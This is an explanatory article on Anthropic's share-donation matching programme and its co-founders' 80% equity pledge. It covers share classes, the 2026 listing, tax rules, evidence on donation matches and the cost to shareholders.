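# Anthropic's Matching of Employee Share Donations and Its Co-Founders' Pledge to Give Away 80% of Their Equity

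## Anthropic's shares, its stock market filing and what was already known

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude family of AI models. When its employees donate shares in the company to charity, Anthropic adds shares of its own under a programme known as the match. Its seven co-founders have each promised to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. Both commitments are in shares, so their dollar value depends on the share price. Until November 2026, that price was set in private funding rounds held months apart. On 19 November the shares began trading on the Nasdaq, and the price has since changed by the minute.

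### The company and its co-founders

Seven people left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to found Anthropic in January 2021, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Chris Olah leads research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and Jack Clark heads the company's Anthropic Institute.

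The seven co-founders named in Anthropic's stock market filing have almost equal holdings, ranging from McCandlish's 231.8 million shares to Brown's 244.2 million. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company before the listing. Benjamin Mann has also been at Anthropic since the beginning and often appears in lists of co-founders, but the filing's definition of co-founders excludes him, so the pledge as stated there covers only the other seven. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Mann's stake.

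Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider more than its shareholders' returns. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty does not set an amount for charity, but it gives the board a stronger defense if a shareholder objects that the company is giving away too much.

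### Shares, options and who votes

Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity, which comes in two main forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance (the exercise price), and it has value only if the share is worth more than that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later, at no charge. Both usually vest in stages while the employee stays at the company, and an employee who leaves early generally loses the part that has not vested. Each co-founder's total includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units that had vested or were due to vest within 60 days of 30 September. Lichtenberg points out that Anthropic did not list the options' exercise prices in its table of holdings, so the totals overstate what the founders own outright. The error is small because the options are under 1% of each stake.

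Anthropic has five classes of stock, but only two are worth money. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Their holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned company that holds 5% of Anthropic's shares for public purposes.

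Classes F, T and E carry votes and no economic rights, so nobody can give them away as wealth. They matter here because they separate control of Anthropic from ownership of it:

- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. It belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own together, the Founder LLC.
- Class T is also a single share. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, uses it to elect a majority of the board.
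- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, for votes on a few limited matters.

A co-founder remains in the Founder LLC as long as he or she keeps at least 2% of the Class A shares held at the listing, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The seven founders could therefore carry out the whole pledge and still control the deciding vote, whereas most founders of public companies would lose much of their influence if they gave away that much stock.

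A holder's percentage of the company depends on which shares one counts. The usual basis is the fully diluted count, which includes all existing shares plus those that would be created if holders turned all their options and similar rights into stock. Anthropic did not state a total in its October filing, but Lichtenberg worked one out. The Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million shares, which Anthropic described as 5% of the fully diluted count on 30 June, assuming Amazon converts all the notes it holds into stock. Dividing 846.8 million by 5% gives about 16.9 billion shares. The public offering then added about 1.1 billion new shares, bringing the total to about 18 billion. This reduced each existing holder's percentage, an effect called dilution, and the co-founders' stake fell from a tenth to about 9.4%.

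A lockup is a period after a listing during which insiders may not sell their shares or, usually, transfer them. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), most of Anthropic's earlier holders face a lockup of up to 180 days and the co-founders one of up to 365 days, though part of the co-founders' stock may be released after about 180 days. Counted from the prospectus date of 18 November 2026, those limits fall on 17 May and 18 November 2027. Either lockup may end earlier, after the company reports certain quarterly results. The lockups also cover gifts, so many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares before spring 2027.

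A donor-advised fund is a charitable account at a sponsoring organisation. The donor gives up ownership and takes the tax deduction at once, then recommends grants to working charities, with no legal deadline for paying out. The filing lists 245 million shares under Dario Amodei's name, including 4.6 million already held in donor-advised funds. He no longer owns those 4.6 million shares but still votes them under proxy agreements.

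### From the last private round to the listing

Anthropic's valuation rose steeply well before the public could buy its shares. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* lists valuations of $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, nearly sixteen times the March 2025 figure. Revenue grew about as fast, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the filing's figures as Sataua reports them.

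On 1 June, four days after the May announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, and submitting it confidentially lets the regulator review a draft before outsiders can read it. The company had not yet decided the price or number of shares.

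On 17 September Anthropic split each share of its Class A and Class N stock into ten. Share counts and prices from before that date need adjusting to be comparable with later ones. Investors in the May round paid about $589 a share, or about $58.90 adjusted for the split. They bought preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack, so even the adjusted price is only a rough guide to what an employee's share was worth at the time.

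The first public sign of what the match would cost came on 4 October. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, by Weinberg for the technology news site The Information, reported that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense connected with giving to nonprofits. The company announced the Public Benefit Fund on 18 October. Its S-1 became public on 26 October, with the price and size of the offering still blank.

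Demand was then higher than the company had planned for. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading opened on 19 November under the symbol ANT. By the time the sale closed on 20 November, the banks running it had fully used their option to buy extra shares, and Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of 1.127 billion shares.

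Nearly all of these were new shares issued by Anthropic. Existing stockholders sold 23.6 million. Anthropic's October filing had named all seven co-founders as selling stockholders but left the amounts blank. Even if the co-founders had sold all 23.6 million shares, that would have been about 1.4% of their combined holding.

At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, according to Canelakes. This is consistent with a count of 18 billion shares, which the table also uses for later prices.

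| Date in 2026 | Price per share | What the price is | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | $58.90 | Last private round, adjusted for the split | $965 billion (as announced) |
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day's close | $1.75 trillion |
| 20 November | $88.91 | Close | $1.6 trillion |
| 23 November | $87.64 | Close | $1.58 trillion |
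| 23–27 November | $73.85 | Low for the week | $1.33 trillion |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Close | $2.18 trillion |
| 4 December | $114.44 | 9:47 am, New York time | $2.06 trillion |

The low and the close of 30 November come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a machine-written summary of reports by CNBC and others. The close of 3 December comes from the same site's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) and is supported by an independent report. On the morning of 4 December, the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), reported that the shares had touched a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44, down 5.45% on the day, which implies a previous close of $121.04.

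The share price rose 68% in less than two weeks, from its low in late November to its record on 4 December. Any dollar figure for Anthropic's giving therefore needs a date. A figure calculated at the offer price is about a third too low at the 3 December close, and one calculated at the low of $73.85 would be even further off.

Some early reports on the co-founders' pledge estimated what they could give if the company passed $1 trillion, which it did when it listed. ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026) described the offer price as implying a valuation well above $1 trillion. With 18 billion shares, the company would drop below that mark only at a price under about $56, and the shares have not traded near that level. When the S-1 came out, Lichtenberg assumed a valuation of $2 trillion, as Wall Street estimates then suggested, and arrived at $27 billion to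 $29 billion for each co-founder. By early December the company's market value had reached $2 trillion too, although it could easily fall back below that.

### What the filing added

Much of what readers learned about Anthropic's giving in late October was already public. Job applicants had been reading about the match for years. An advertisement for research staff mentioned "optional equity donation matching" alongside generous vacation and flexible hours. In July 2025 the company's general careers page, *Join the team*, offered to match donations 1-to-1, and listed this with benefits such as a wellness stipend and daily meals. The current page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, has the same line.

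Dario Amodei had set out the co-founders' pledge nine months earlier, in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, and the company "reaffirmed" it in the S-1, according to Sataua. The Public Benefit Fund had been public knowledge for eight days.

Anthropic's October filing added mostly numbers and legal terms to what was already known. It listed each founder's holding to within ten shares, whereas outsiders had previously had to guess at the founders' wealth. It described the pledge as "voluntary, revocable", which means that neither investors nor charities can enforce it. It also set out in full the arrangement that lets founders give away their stock and keep their votes.

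Two days after the announcement, The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, noted that Anthropic had not said which class of shares the fund would hold or how the company would govern it. The S-1 later specified the class and exact number of shares. The fund's governance remained largely unspecified, and in late November the company was still promising further details.

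Anthropic filed the plan documents for its donation match as exhibits to the S-1. Before that, the only public evidence of the match was a line in a list of staff benefits and whatever employees chose to disclose. The careers page mentioned only the 1-to-1 rate open to new recruits. Canelakes reports that, under the plan documents, the company donates three of its own shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges. She also reports that about half the staff take part.

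## How the employee match works

The match applies to gifts of shares, not cash, and how generous it is depends on when the employee joined. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the terms are in one of fourteen material contracts attached to the S-1.

### From pledge to grant

Taking part is optional, and about half of employees do. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report (Pollard, 2026), puts the workforce at 5,300, so roughly 2,650 people would be taking part. Some of them may have pledged only a small part of their stock.

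The seven co-founders are not eligible for the match, so Anthropic adds no shares to the 80% of their equity they have pledged to give away. If they had been eligible on the most generous terms, a 3-to-1 match on half of their 1.69 billion shares, Anthropic would have contributed about 2.5 billion shares, or 14% of the company, at other shareholders' expense.

An employee who joins the match pledges part of her equity, which Anthropic caps at a fraction of her grant. Most grants vest over several years, so she may be promising stock that she does not yet own and would lose if she left early. She can transfer a restricted stock unit only after it vests and becomes a share. If she holds options, she must also pay the exercise price before she can transfer the shares.

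An employee's gift becomes final when she transfers the shares, which for most pledged stock cannot happen until the lockup ends. US tax law allows a deduction only for a completed gift, so she cannot deduct shares she could still take back. Before the transfer, she has made a promise under a company plan. American courts differ on whether a charity can enforce a promise to give when the donor gets nothing in return. A promise made in exchange for something is usually easier to enforce, and here the company offers its own shares in exchange. The company also has no gift to match if she keeps her shares, which gives her a practical reason to follow through that the co-founders don't have.

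According to Pollard, Anthropic makes its matching contribution in Class N shares. These generally become Class A shares when sold to an outside buyer, so a charity can sell its matched shares at the market price. Until it sells them, the charity has a financial stake in the company but no say in running it.

Class A shares are different because a charity that receives them would normally get their votes too. But Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits, which are agreements in which charitable shareholders give their votes to Dario Amodei and cannot take them back.

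The recipient must be a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers most American nonprofits that can receive tax-deductible gifts. These charities may not support candidates for office and may lobby only within limits. An employee who thinks political spending would do more good has to pay for it with after-tax money from the shares she keeps, and Anthropic does not match it.

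Sponsors of donor-advised funds are 501(c)(3) charities too, and Anthropic works with several of them. Pollard names Daffy, which offers such accounts online. An employee who gives shares to a donor-advised fund can still recommend grants, while one who gives them directly to an operating charity, such as a food bank, gives up all control of the money. The sponsor can refuse a recommendation but rarely does when the recipient is eligible. Most sponsors sell donated stock soon after receiving it, which fixes the amount available for grants unless the account then invests the proceeds.

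Anthropic decides how many shares to add to an employee's gift, and the employee recommends which charities receive grants from the combined shares. At a 3-to-1 match, three quarters of the money she directs comes from Anthropic.

### The old terms and the new

In a 2022 job listing, Anthropic offered to match employees' equity donations 3-to-1, on up to 50% of their equity grant. Those terms apply to people who joined in 2024 or earlier. People hired after 2024 get a 1-to-1 match on up to 25%.

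Early employees kept the old ratio. It still appears in the plan documents filed in October 2026, well over a year after Anthropic began advertising the lower one on its careers page.

The old terms probably still account for most of the match. Canelakes cites an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion. That is an average ratio of 2.3-to-1, which implies that about 65% of pledged shares get the 3-to-1 match and the rest get 1-to-1. Most of today's staff joined after 2024, but people who came earlier tend to hold many more shares each because they received their equity when the company was worth far less.

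The table shows what the two sets of terms mean for an employee with 100,000 shares who gives as much as the company will match. It uses the offer price of $83.

| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined in 2025 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee gives | 50,000 ($4.15 million) | 25,000 ($2.08 million) |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 150,000 ($12.45 million) | 25,000 ($2.08 million) |
| Shares charity receives | 200,000 ($16.6 million) | 50,000 ($4.15 million) |
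| Shares the employee keeps | 50,000 ($4.15 million) | 75,000 ($6.23 million) |

Charity receives four times as much under the old terms. The higher match ratio doubles the amount, since charity receives four shares for each one donated instead of two. The higher ceiling doubles it again by letting the earlier employee donate twice as many shares with a match. Anthropic's own contribution is six times as large.

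These amounts change with the share price. The earlier employee's 200,000 shares would have been worth $14.8 million at the late November low of $73.85 and $24.2 million at the close on 3 December.

Most companies that match employee donations cap the match in dollars. Microsoft, for example, has long matched its American employees' gifts up to $15,000 a year. Anthropic caps its match at a fraction of each employee's equity grant, so the value of its promise rises with its share price and has no fixed dollar limit. Anthropic was a small private company when its job listings offered the 3-to-1 match in shares.

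### How the tax system treats a gift of shares

The federal government also subsidizes American employees' donations. An employee who sells shares she has held for more than a year owes federal tax of up to 23.8% on any gain. If she gives the shares to a public charity instead, nobody pays that tax, and she can deduct their full market value, including the untaxed gain, from her taxable income. A donor-advised fund counts as a public charity for this purpose. Anthropic's employees in other countries fall under local tax laws, which can be less generous.

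The full deduction requires a holding period of more than a year. Someone who gives away shares sooner can generally deduct no more than her basis, which is her cost for tax purposes. With restricted stock units, the year starts when she receives the shares. She owes income tax on their value at that point, and this value becomes her basis. If she gives them away a month later, she loses little of the deduction, because the shares have had little time to gain value. But an option holder's year starts only when she exercises the option, and if she joined early, she may have a very low exercise price and a large gain.

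An employee gets no deduction for the company's matching shares, because she never owned them. Anthropic can claim one under the separate rules for corporations. Since 2026, those rules have allowed a corporation to deduct only the portion of its gifts between 1% and 10% of its taxable income.

#### Limits on the deduction

Each year, a donor can deduct gifts of appreciated shares to public charities up to 30% of her adjusted gross income, which is her total income before most deductions. The limit for cash is 60%. She can carry any excess forward for up to five more years.

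The 30% limit matters a good deal for someone who gives away half of her wealth. Suppose the employee in the table has a salary of $400,000 and paid almost nothing for her shares. She makes her whole gift in one year and sells all her remaining shares at $83 each over six years, starting that year. Under the old terms, she sells $4.15 million of stock and earns $2.4 million in salary over those six years, for a total income of $6.55 million. She can deduct at most 30% of that, just under $2 million, so more than half of her $4.15 million gift is never deductible.

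Under the new terms, she gives less and sells more. Her income over the six years is about $8.6 million, so the 30% limit is about $2.6 million, and her $2.08 million gift fits within it. The employees who give the most under the match are therefore the most likely to exceed the deduction limit. They can reduce the problem by spreading their gifts over more years, or by giving in years when a large block of stock vests and raises their income.

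#### What changed in 2026

Congress made the deduction slightly less valuable in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025. Since the start of 2026, donors who itemise have been able to deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. Someone with an income of $5 million gets no deduction for the first $25,000 she gives. The Act also limits the saving for people in the top 37% tax bracket to 35% of the amount they deduct, so a $1 million deduction now saves them $350,000 instead of $370,000.

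Anyone who could have completed a gift in 2025 had a small tax incentive to do so before the year ended. Both tax changes are minor compared with the match, which at least doubles the number of shares that reach charity.

#### Private foundations and unlisted shares

Some wealthy donors prefer a private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one person or family and often stays under their control. Until Anthropic listed, this was a poor choice for its shares, because a donor who gives unlisted stock to a private foundation can normally deduct only her basis, which for an early employee might be close to zero. She can deduct the full value if she gives the same stock to a donor-advised fund, provided she has held the shares for more than a year and an independent appraiser supports the figure.

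The difference reflects a worry about abuse. Unlisted shares have no public price that tax authorities can check a donor's valuation against. When the donor also controls the foundation, nobody there has much reason to object to a valuation that is too high, or to insist that the money reach working charities soon.

The listing removes much of this disadvantage. Donors can now deduct the market value of shares given to a foundation if market quotations for the shares are readily available and the donor's family has not given foundations more than 10% of the company's stock. The deduction is still limited to 20% of the donor's income, compared with 30% for gifts to a donor-advised fund. Before the November listing, a donor-advised fund was the better choice for anyone who wanted a deduction.

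#### What it costs an employee to give

The tax rules and the match together make giving very cheap for some employees. An employee who sells a share worth $83, with a basis close to zero, keeps about $63 after federal tax. If she instead gives it away and deducts its value from income taxed at the top rate, she saves about $29 in tax, which leaves her about $34 worse off than if she had sold it.

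| Terms | Charity receives | Cost to the employee of each dollar received |
|---|---|---|
| No match | $83 | 41 cents |
| 1-to-1 | $166 | 21 cents |
| 3-to-1 | $332 | 10 cents |

An early employee can send a dollar to charity at a cost of about 10 cents. The cost is higher for employees who have run out of deductions, or whose deductions only offset capital gains, which are taxed at a lower rate than salary.

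### Whether a richer match makes people give more

The experimental evidence that people give more when giving costs them this little is surprisingly weak. The best-known test is *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), by the economists Dean Karlan and John List. They worked with a liberal American nonprofit that mailed fundraising letters to 50,083 previous donors in 2005. A third received an ordinary letter. The rest received a letter that also said another supporter would match their gift, at a randomly assigned ratio of 1-to-1, 2-to-1 or 3-to-1. Karlan and List also varied the suggested donation and the stated maximum for the match.

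| Offer in the letter | Recipients who gave | Average given per letter mailed | With the match added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1-to-1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | about $1.90 |
| 2-to-1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | about $3.10 |
| 3-to-1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | about $3.75 |

Offering a match raised the chance of a gift by 22% and the amount raised per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. Raising the ratio from 1-to-1 to 2-to-1 or higher had no clear further effect.

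Each ratio was offered by mail to about 11,000 people, but only some 230 to 250 of them gave anything. With so few gifts of such different sizes, Karlan and List could easily have missed a true difference of a fifth between ratios, in either direction. The effect of having a match was large in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and close to zero in the others.

Later experiments were, if anything, less encouraging for matches. *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (2008), by Daniel Rondeau and List, found that donors to an environmental group gave more when told that someone had already made a large gift, but not when offered a match. *Small Matches and Charitable Giving* (2011), by Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir, tested a 1-to-1 match and a smaller one on nearly 20,000 previous donors and found only weak evidence that either worked. Active supporters tended to respond well,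 while people who had stopped giving did not respond or gave less.

Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found signs that a match can replace some of what donors would have given themselves. *Matched Fundraising* (2011) describes letters that the Bavarian State Opera sent to its customers to raise money for a children's project. Among people who gave, the average donation was about €74 with a plain letter and €132 when the letter mentioned that a donor had already committed €60,000. The average was €101 when the letter said that this donor would add 50 cents to every euro, and €92 with a full 1-to-1 match. Both matches brought in larger donations than the plain letter, but announcing the large gift raised more from the public than using the same money as a match.

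Tax records offer evidence on much larger gifts. In *How Does Charitable Giving Respond to Incentives and Income?* (2011), Jon Bakija and Bradley Heim followed more than 550,000 tax returns from 1979 to 2006, in a sample weighted heavily towards rich households. The after-tax cost of giving a dollar varied because tax rates differed between states and changed over time. They estimated that a lasting 1% fall in this cost raised giving by slightly more than 1%.

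This suggests that rich donors respond strongly to price, which the mail experiments seem to contradict. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define giving. Bakija and Heim measured what charities received, while Karlan and List's main result concerns what donors paid. If halving the price of getting a dollar to charity doubles what the charity receives, the donor pays the same as before. Roughly this happened when Karlan and List moved from a 1-to-1 to a 3-to-1 match. Donors' own gifts stayed level, and the total including the match doubled.

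If Anthropic's employees behave in the same way, the richer ratio sends twice as much to charity, but employees don't give up more shares, and the company's other shareholders pay for the increase. The match is then a success if its purpose is to fund charities, but less of one if its purpose is to encourage employees to be more generous.

#### From small gifts to millions in shares

Results from fundraising letters may not apply to this match. The average gift in Karlan and List's experiment was under $50, and few people work out the price of a gift that size. An employee deciding about $4 million has good reason to hire a tax adviser and compare the terms closely, so she may respond to a match ratio that someone opening a letter would ignore.

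Donors also have reason to doubt that a match offered in a fundraising letter changes anything, because the wealthy supporter behind it might well give the full amount regardless of what others give. Anthropic's employees have less reason to doubt their match, because the company donates no matching shares if an employee donates none.

The decision also differs from responding to a fundraising letter, which usually means giving a little money now. An employee using the match commits up to half of what may become nearly all her wealth, often when the stock is hard to value and impossible to sell. Her colleagues may be making the same decision, and people with no other idea of how much is normal to give could take the 50% ceiling as a recommendation.

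Some of these differences could reduce the effect of a high ratio. An employee who wants a particular charity to receive $4 million needs to give only $1 million of stock at 3-to-1, compared with $2 million at 1-to-1, so the better match lets her keep more for herself. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible with her money might instead give everything that Anthropic will match. Anthropic recruited many of its first employees from circles interested in effective giving, so such people probably make up a larger share of its staff than of a mailing list.

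#### Why Anthropic's own staff would not settle it

Anthropic has in effect tried two match ratios on its employees. If people who joined in 2022 have pledged a larger part of their stock than people who joined in 2026, the 3-to-1 match might be the reason, but this comparison may not be enough to show that.

The two groups differ in too many other ways. People who joined in the first years chose a small company with an uncertain future and a strong focus on AI safety, and many of them already had ties to effective altruism. Their shares have also gained far more value. Someone with $50 million in stock can give away half and still be rich, whereas a recent hire may want the money for a house. Early employees have also had longer to think about giving, and more of their stock has vested. The terms may also have affected who applied, because a 3-to-1 match is worth most to someone who already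 intends to give.

A better comparison would use people who joined in late 2024 and early 2025. They would have entered much the same company at similar valuations, and most would have had little control over which side of the cutoff they fell on. But Anthropic reduced the match ratio and the ceiling together, so if the later group pledged less, the cause could be the lower ratio or the 25% ceiling.

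Data on individual pledges would help to separate the effect of the ceiling from that of the ratio. A large cluster of recent hires at exactly 25% would suggest that many would give more if Anthropic raised the ceiling. If most recent hires had pledged well below 25%, the ceiling would not explain the difference, and the ratio would be a more likely cause. To check this, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish the size of each pledge and the employee's hiring date, without names.

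## What the match costs shareholders

Anthropic matches employees' share donations by giving charities newly created shares, which uses no cash but dilutes every existing shareholder. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic valued these gifts at almost $2 billion, nearly twice what it recorded for employees' stock pay.

### How a gift of shares becomes an expense

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, each worth $10. It gives three new shares to a charity. The company still has the same assets, but their value is now split among 103 shares, so each is worth about $9.71. The charity's shares are worth about $29, which is the amount the earlier shareholders have lost between them.

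American companies account for a donation of their own shares much as if they had sold the shares and donated the money. They record the shares' market value as an expense, which reduces profit, and add the same amount to the capital that shareholders have paid in. The two entries cancel out, so the company's total equity doesn't change, and neither does its cash.

A company records an unconditional promise to give when it makes it. If the promise depends on something that may never happen, the company records it only once that happens. Anthropic's match depends on an employee earning her shares and giving them away, so the natural time to record it is when she transfers them. The company might record the match sooner if she irrevocably pledges shares she already owns.

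The charge also depends on the share price at that time. Suppose an employee pledged 50,000 shares in 2023, when each was worth $1, and Anthropic promised to add 150,000. If she transfers her shares when the price is $100, Anthropic records an expense of $15 million, a hundred times what its promise would have cost in 2023.

By contrast, when a company pays employees in restricted stock units, it normally values each unit at the share price on the grant date and spreads that cost over the vesting period. If Anthropic had granted the same 150,000 shares to the employee herself in 2023, it would have recorded $150,000 in total, however high the price went later. So the match can look expensive compared with stock pay partly because Anthropic measures it at newer, higher prices.

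### The charges so far

Before the listing, Anthropic gave prospective investors figures that included a charge of more than $660 million for the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, Weinberg reported in October. The charge was $540 million for all of 2025 and about $125 million for the first quarter of 2026. Together these come to about $665 million, so nearly all of the 2025 charge must have fallen in the last three months of the year.

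Americans do much of their giving in December, and the end of 2025 was the last chance to give before the tax deduction became less generous. One would expect a large charge in the fourth quarter if Anthropic records the match when employees complete their gifts.

The next figure was much larger, at $2.0 billion of match charges for the third quarter. Anthropic reported it in the amended S-1 of 2 November, which is quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a more exact amount of $1.96 billion.

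The second quarter's charge for the match has to be estimated from the company's profit margins. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating profit of $974 million for that quarter and an adjusted margin of 19%, which excludes the costs of stock pay and the match. Revenue was $11.6 billion, so those two costs must have totaled about $1.2 billion. If stock pay was no higher than the following quarter's $1.07 billion, the match cost at least $100 million.

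| Quarter of 2026 | Match charge | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | about $125 million | $4.7 billion | –$1.67 billion |
| April–June | $0.1 billion to $1.2 billion (estimate) | $11.6 billion | $974 million |
| July–September | $1.96 billion | $17.0 billion | –$567 million |

Without the match, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. The company blamed its loss mainly on the match and on $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, which cost more than its long-term contracts.

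Much of the rise since 2025 probably comes from a higher share price. By May 2026 Anthropic's valuation was about five times that of September 2025 and two and a half times that of February 2026. At the May valuation, the shares behind the $540 million charge would have cost between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion. Anthropic may therefore have given away about as many shares in late 2025 as in the third quarter of 2026.

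The lockup would stop most employees from donating shares once the company listed, so some may have completed gifts early, in the summer of 2026.

Few companies give away this much. Walmart, one of the largest corporate donors in the United States, has reported giving more than $1.5 billion a year in recent years, mostly in donated goods, and Anthropic's match charge was larger than that in a single quarter. American corporations together gave about $44 billion in 2024, according to the annual survey *Giving USA*.

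### What adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic publishes an adjusted operating profit alongside the figure that accounting rules require. For the third quarter, the required figure was a loss of $567 million, or 3% of revenue. Adding back $1.07 billion of stock pay and $1.96 billion for the match gives an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

Many technology companies leave stock pay out of their adjusted profit. If Anthropic had left out only stock pay, its margin would have been 3%. The other 12 percentage points come from leaving out the match.

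There is a case for leaving the charge out of adjusted figures. It uses no cash, and it rises and falls with the share price and with employees' decisions about when to give. Excluding it may give investors a clearer view of whether Anthropic earns more from selling Claude than it spends on running it. The Securities and Exchange Commission warns companies against adjusted figures that leave out normal, recurring cash expenses, but the match is not a cash expense. Companies must show the official figure at least as prominently as the adjusted one.

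Adjusted profit leaves out the charge for the match, so an investor who uses it has to count the cost to shareholders elsewhere, usually by dividing the company's value by a share count that includes the shares it will give away. An investor who also subtracts the charge from profit counts the cost twice, and one who does neither treats the match as free.

Future charges could be much larger than those so far. If employees transferred 25% of their pledged stock in the first few months after the lockup, Anthropic would add about 140 million shares. At $100 each, the charge would be $14 billion in one quarter, not far below the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. A huge reported loss would then be a poor measure of how the business was doing.

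### How much of the company the match gives away

Canelakes reports that TechCrunch estimated the match at $53 billion, assuming a share price of $95. That is about 560 million shares, or 3.3% of the roughly 16.9 billion fully diluted shares that existed before the listing.

The percentage is a little lower now, because the public offering increased the number of shares to about 18 billion. When the offering closed, Anthropic also sold 313 million Class N shares privately to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which raised the total to about 18.4 billion. Matching shares would come to about 3% of that total, so an investor who owned 1% of Anthropic would end up with about 0.97%.

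This percentage barely depends on the share price, because Anthropic matches donations in shares. The 560 million shares would have been worth about $41 billion at the late November low of $73.85 and $68 billion at the close on 3 December, but would have diluted shareholders equally at either price. The percentage changes if employees leave before their pledged stock vests, or if new recruits join the programme. It would also be lower if the fully diluted count already included some of the matching shares.

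The listing diluted shareholders more than twice as much as the match would. Anthropic sold 1.42 billion new shares in the public offering and the private sale, and received about $118 billion for them before fees. Selling new shares at a fair price need not reduce the value of existing shares, because the money raised makes the company worth more, but the match brings in no money.

Three percent is also small compared with the daily movements of Anthropic's stock, which fell 8.5% on its second day of trading, so a shareholder would struggle to see the match's effect on the price. Across all shareholders, the match is still a transfer of tens of billions of dollars. About 9% of the cost falls on the co-founders, who can't use the match.

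### Whether shareholders should pay for employees' causes

Shareholders pay for the matching shares, but employees recommend where the money goes. An investor may therefore help fund a charity they consider useless or even harmful. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine* that executives who give a company's money to good causes are spending other people's money, and that shareholders who want to donate can do so themselves.

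Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales disagree with much of Friedman's view in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), but their argument gives little support to corporate donations. They think companies should sometimes accept lower profits to avoid doing harm, such as polluting a river, because shareholders can't clean up the river as cheaply afterwards. But shareholders can usually give to charity just as effectively as the company can.

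A company can also let its shareholders choose which charities it gives to. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway did this from 1981 to 2003, paying a set amount per share to charities that eligible shareholders named. It stopped after opponents of abortion boycotted one of its subsidiaries over some of the gifts. Anthropic would probably face similar disputes if it let millions of public investors direct the match.

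One reply to the objection is that buyers knew about the match before they invested. Anthropic had advertised it to job applicants for years, and the plan documents and third-quarter charge were public more than two weeks before the company set its offer price. If investors took the match into account, they paid a little less for each share, and most of the cost fell on people who already owned stock. Those owners include employees and venture investors who bought in when the match was already a standard benefit.

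This works only if buyers could estimate the cost reasonably well. They could tell little from a $2 billion charge in one quarter about how much was still to come. TechCrunch published its estimate on 19 November, a day after Anthropic priced the shares. Large investors could have made their own estimates earlier, but someone buying a few shares through an app probably hadn't made one.

Another reply is that the match helps Anthropic recruit and keep staff, so shareholders get something in return. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-entry business for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019) and found that mentioning the firm's charitable work in its job advertisements increased applications by about 25%. Their applicants wanted short-term clerical work, though, and AI researchers choosing between offers worth millions may behave differently.

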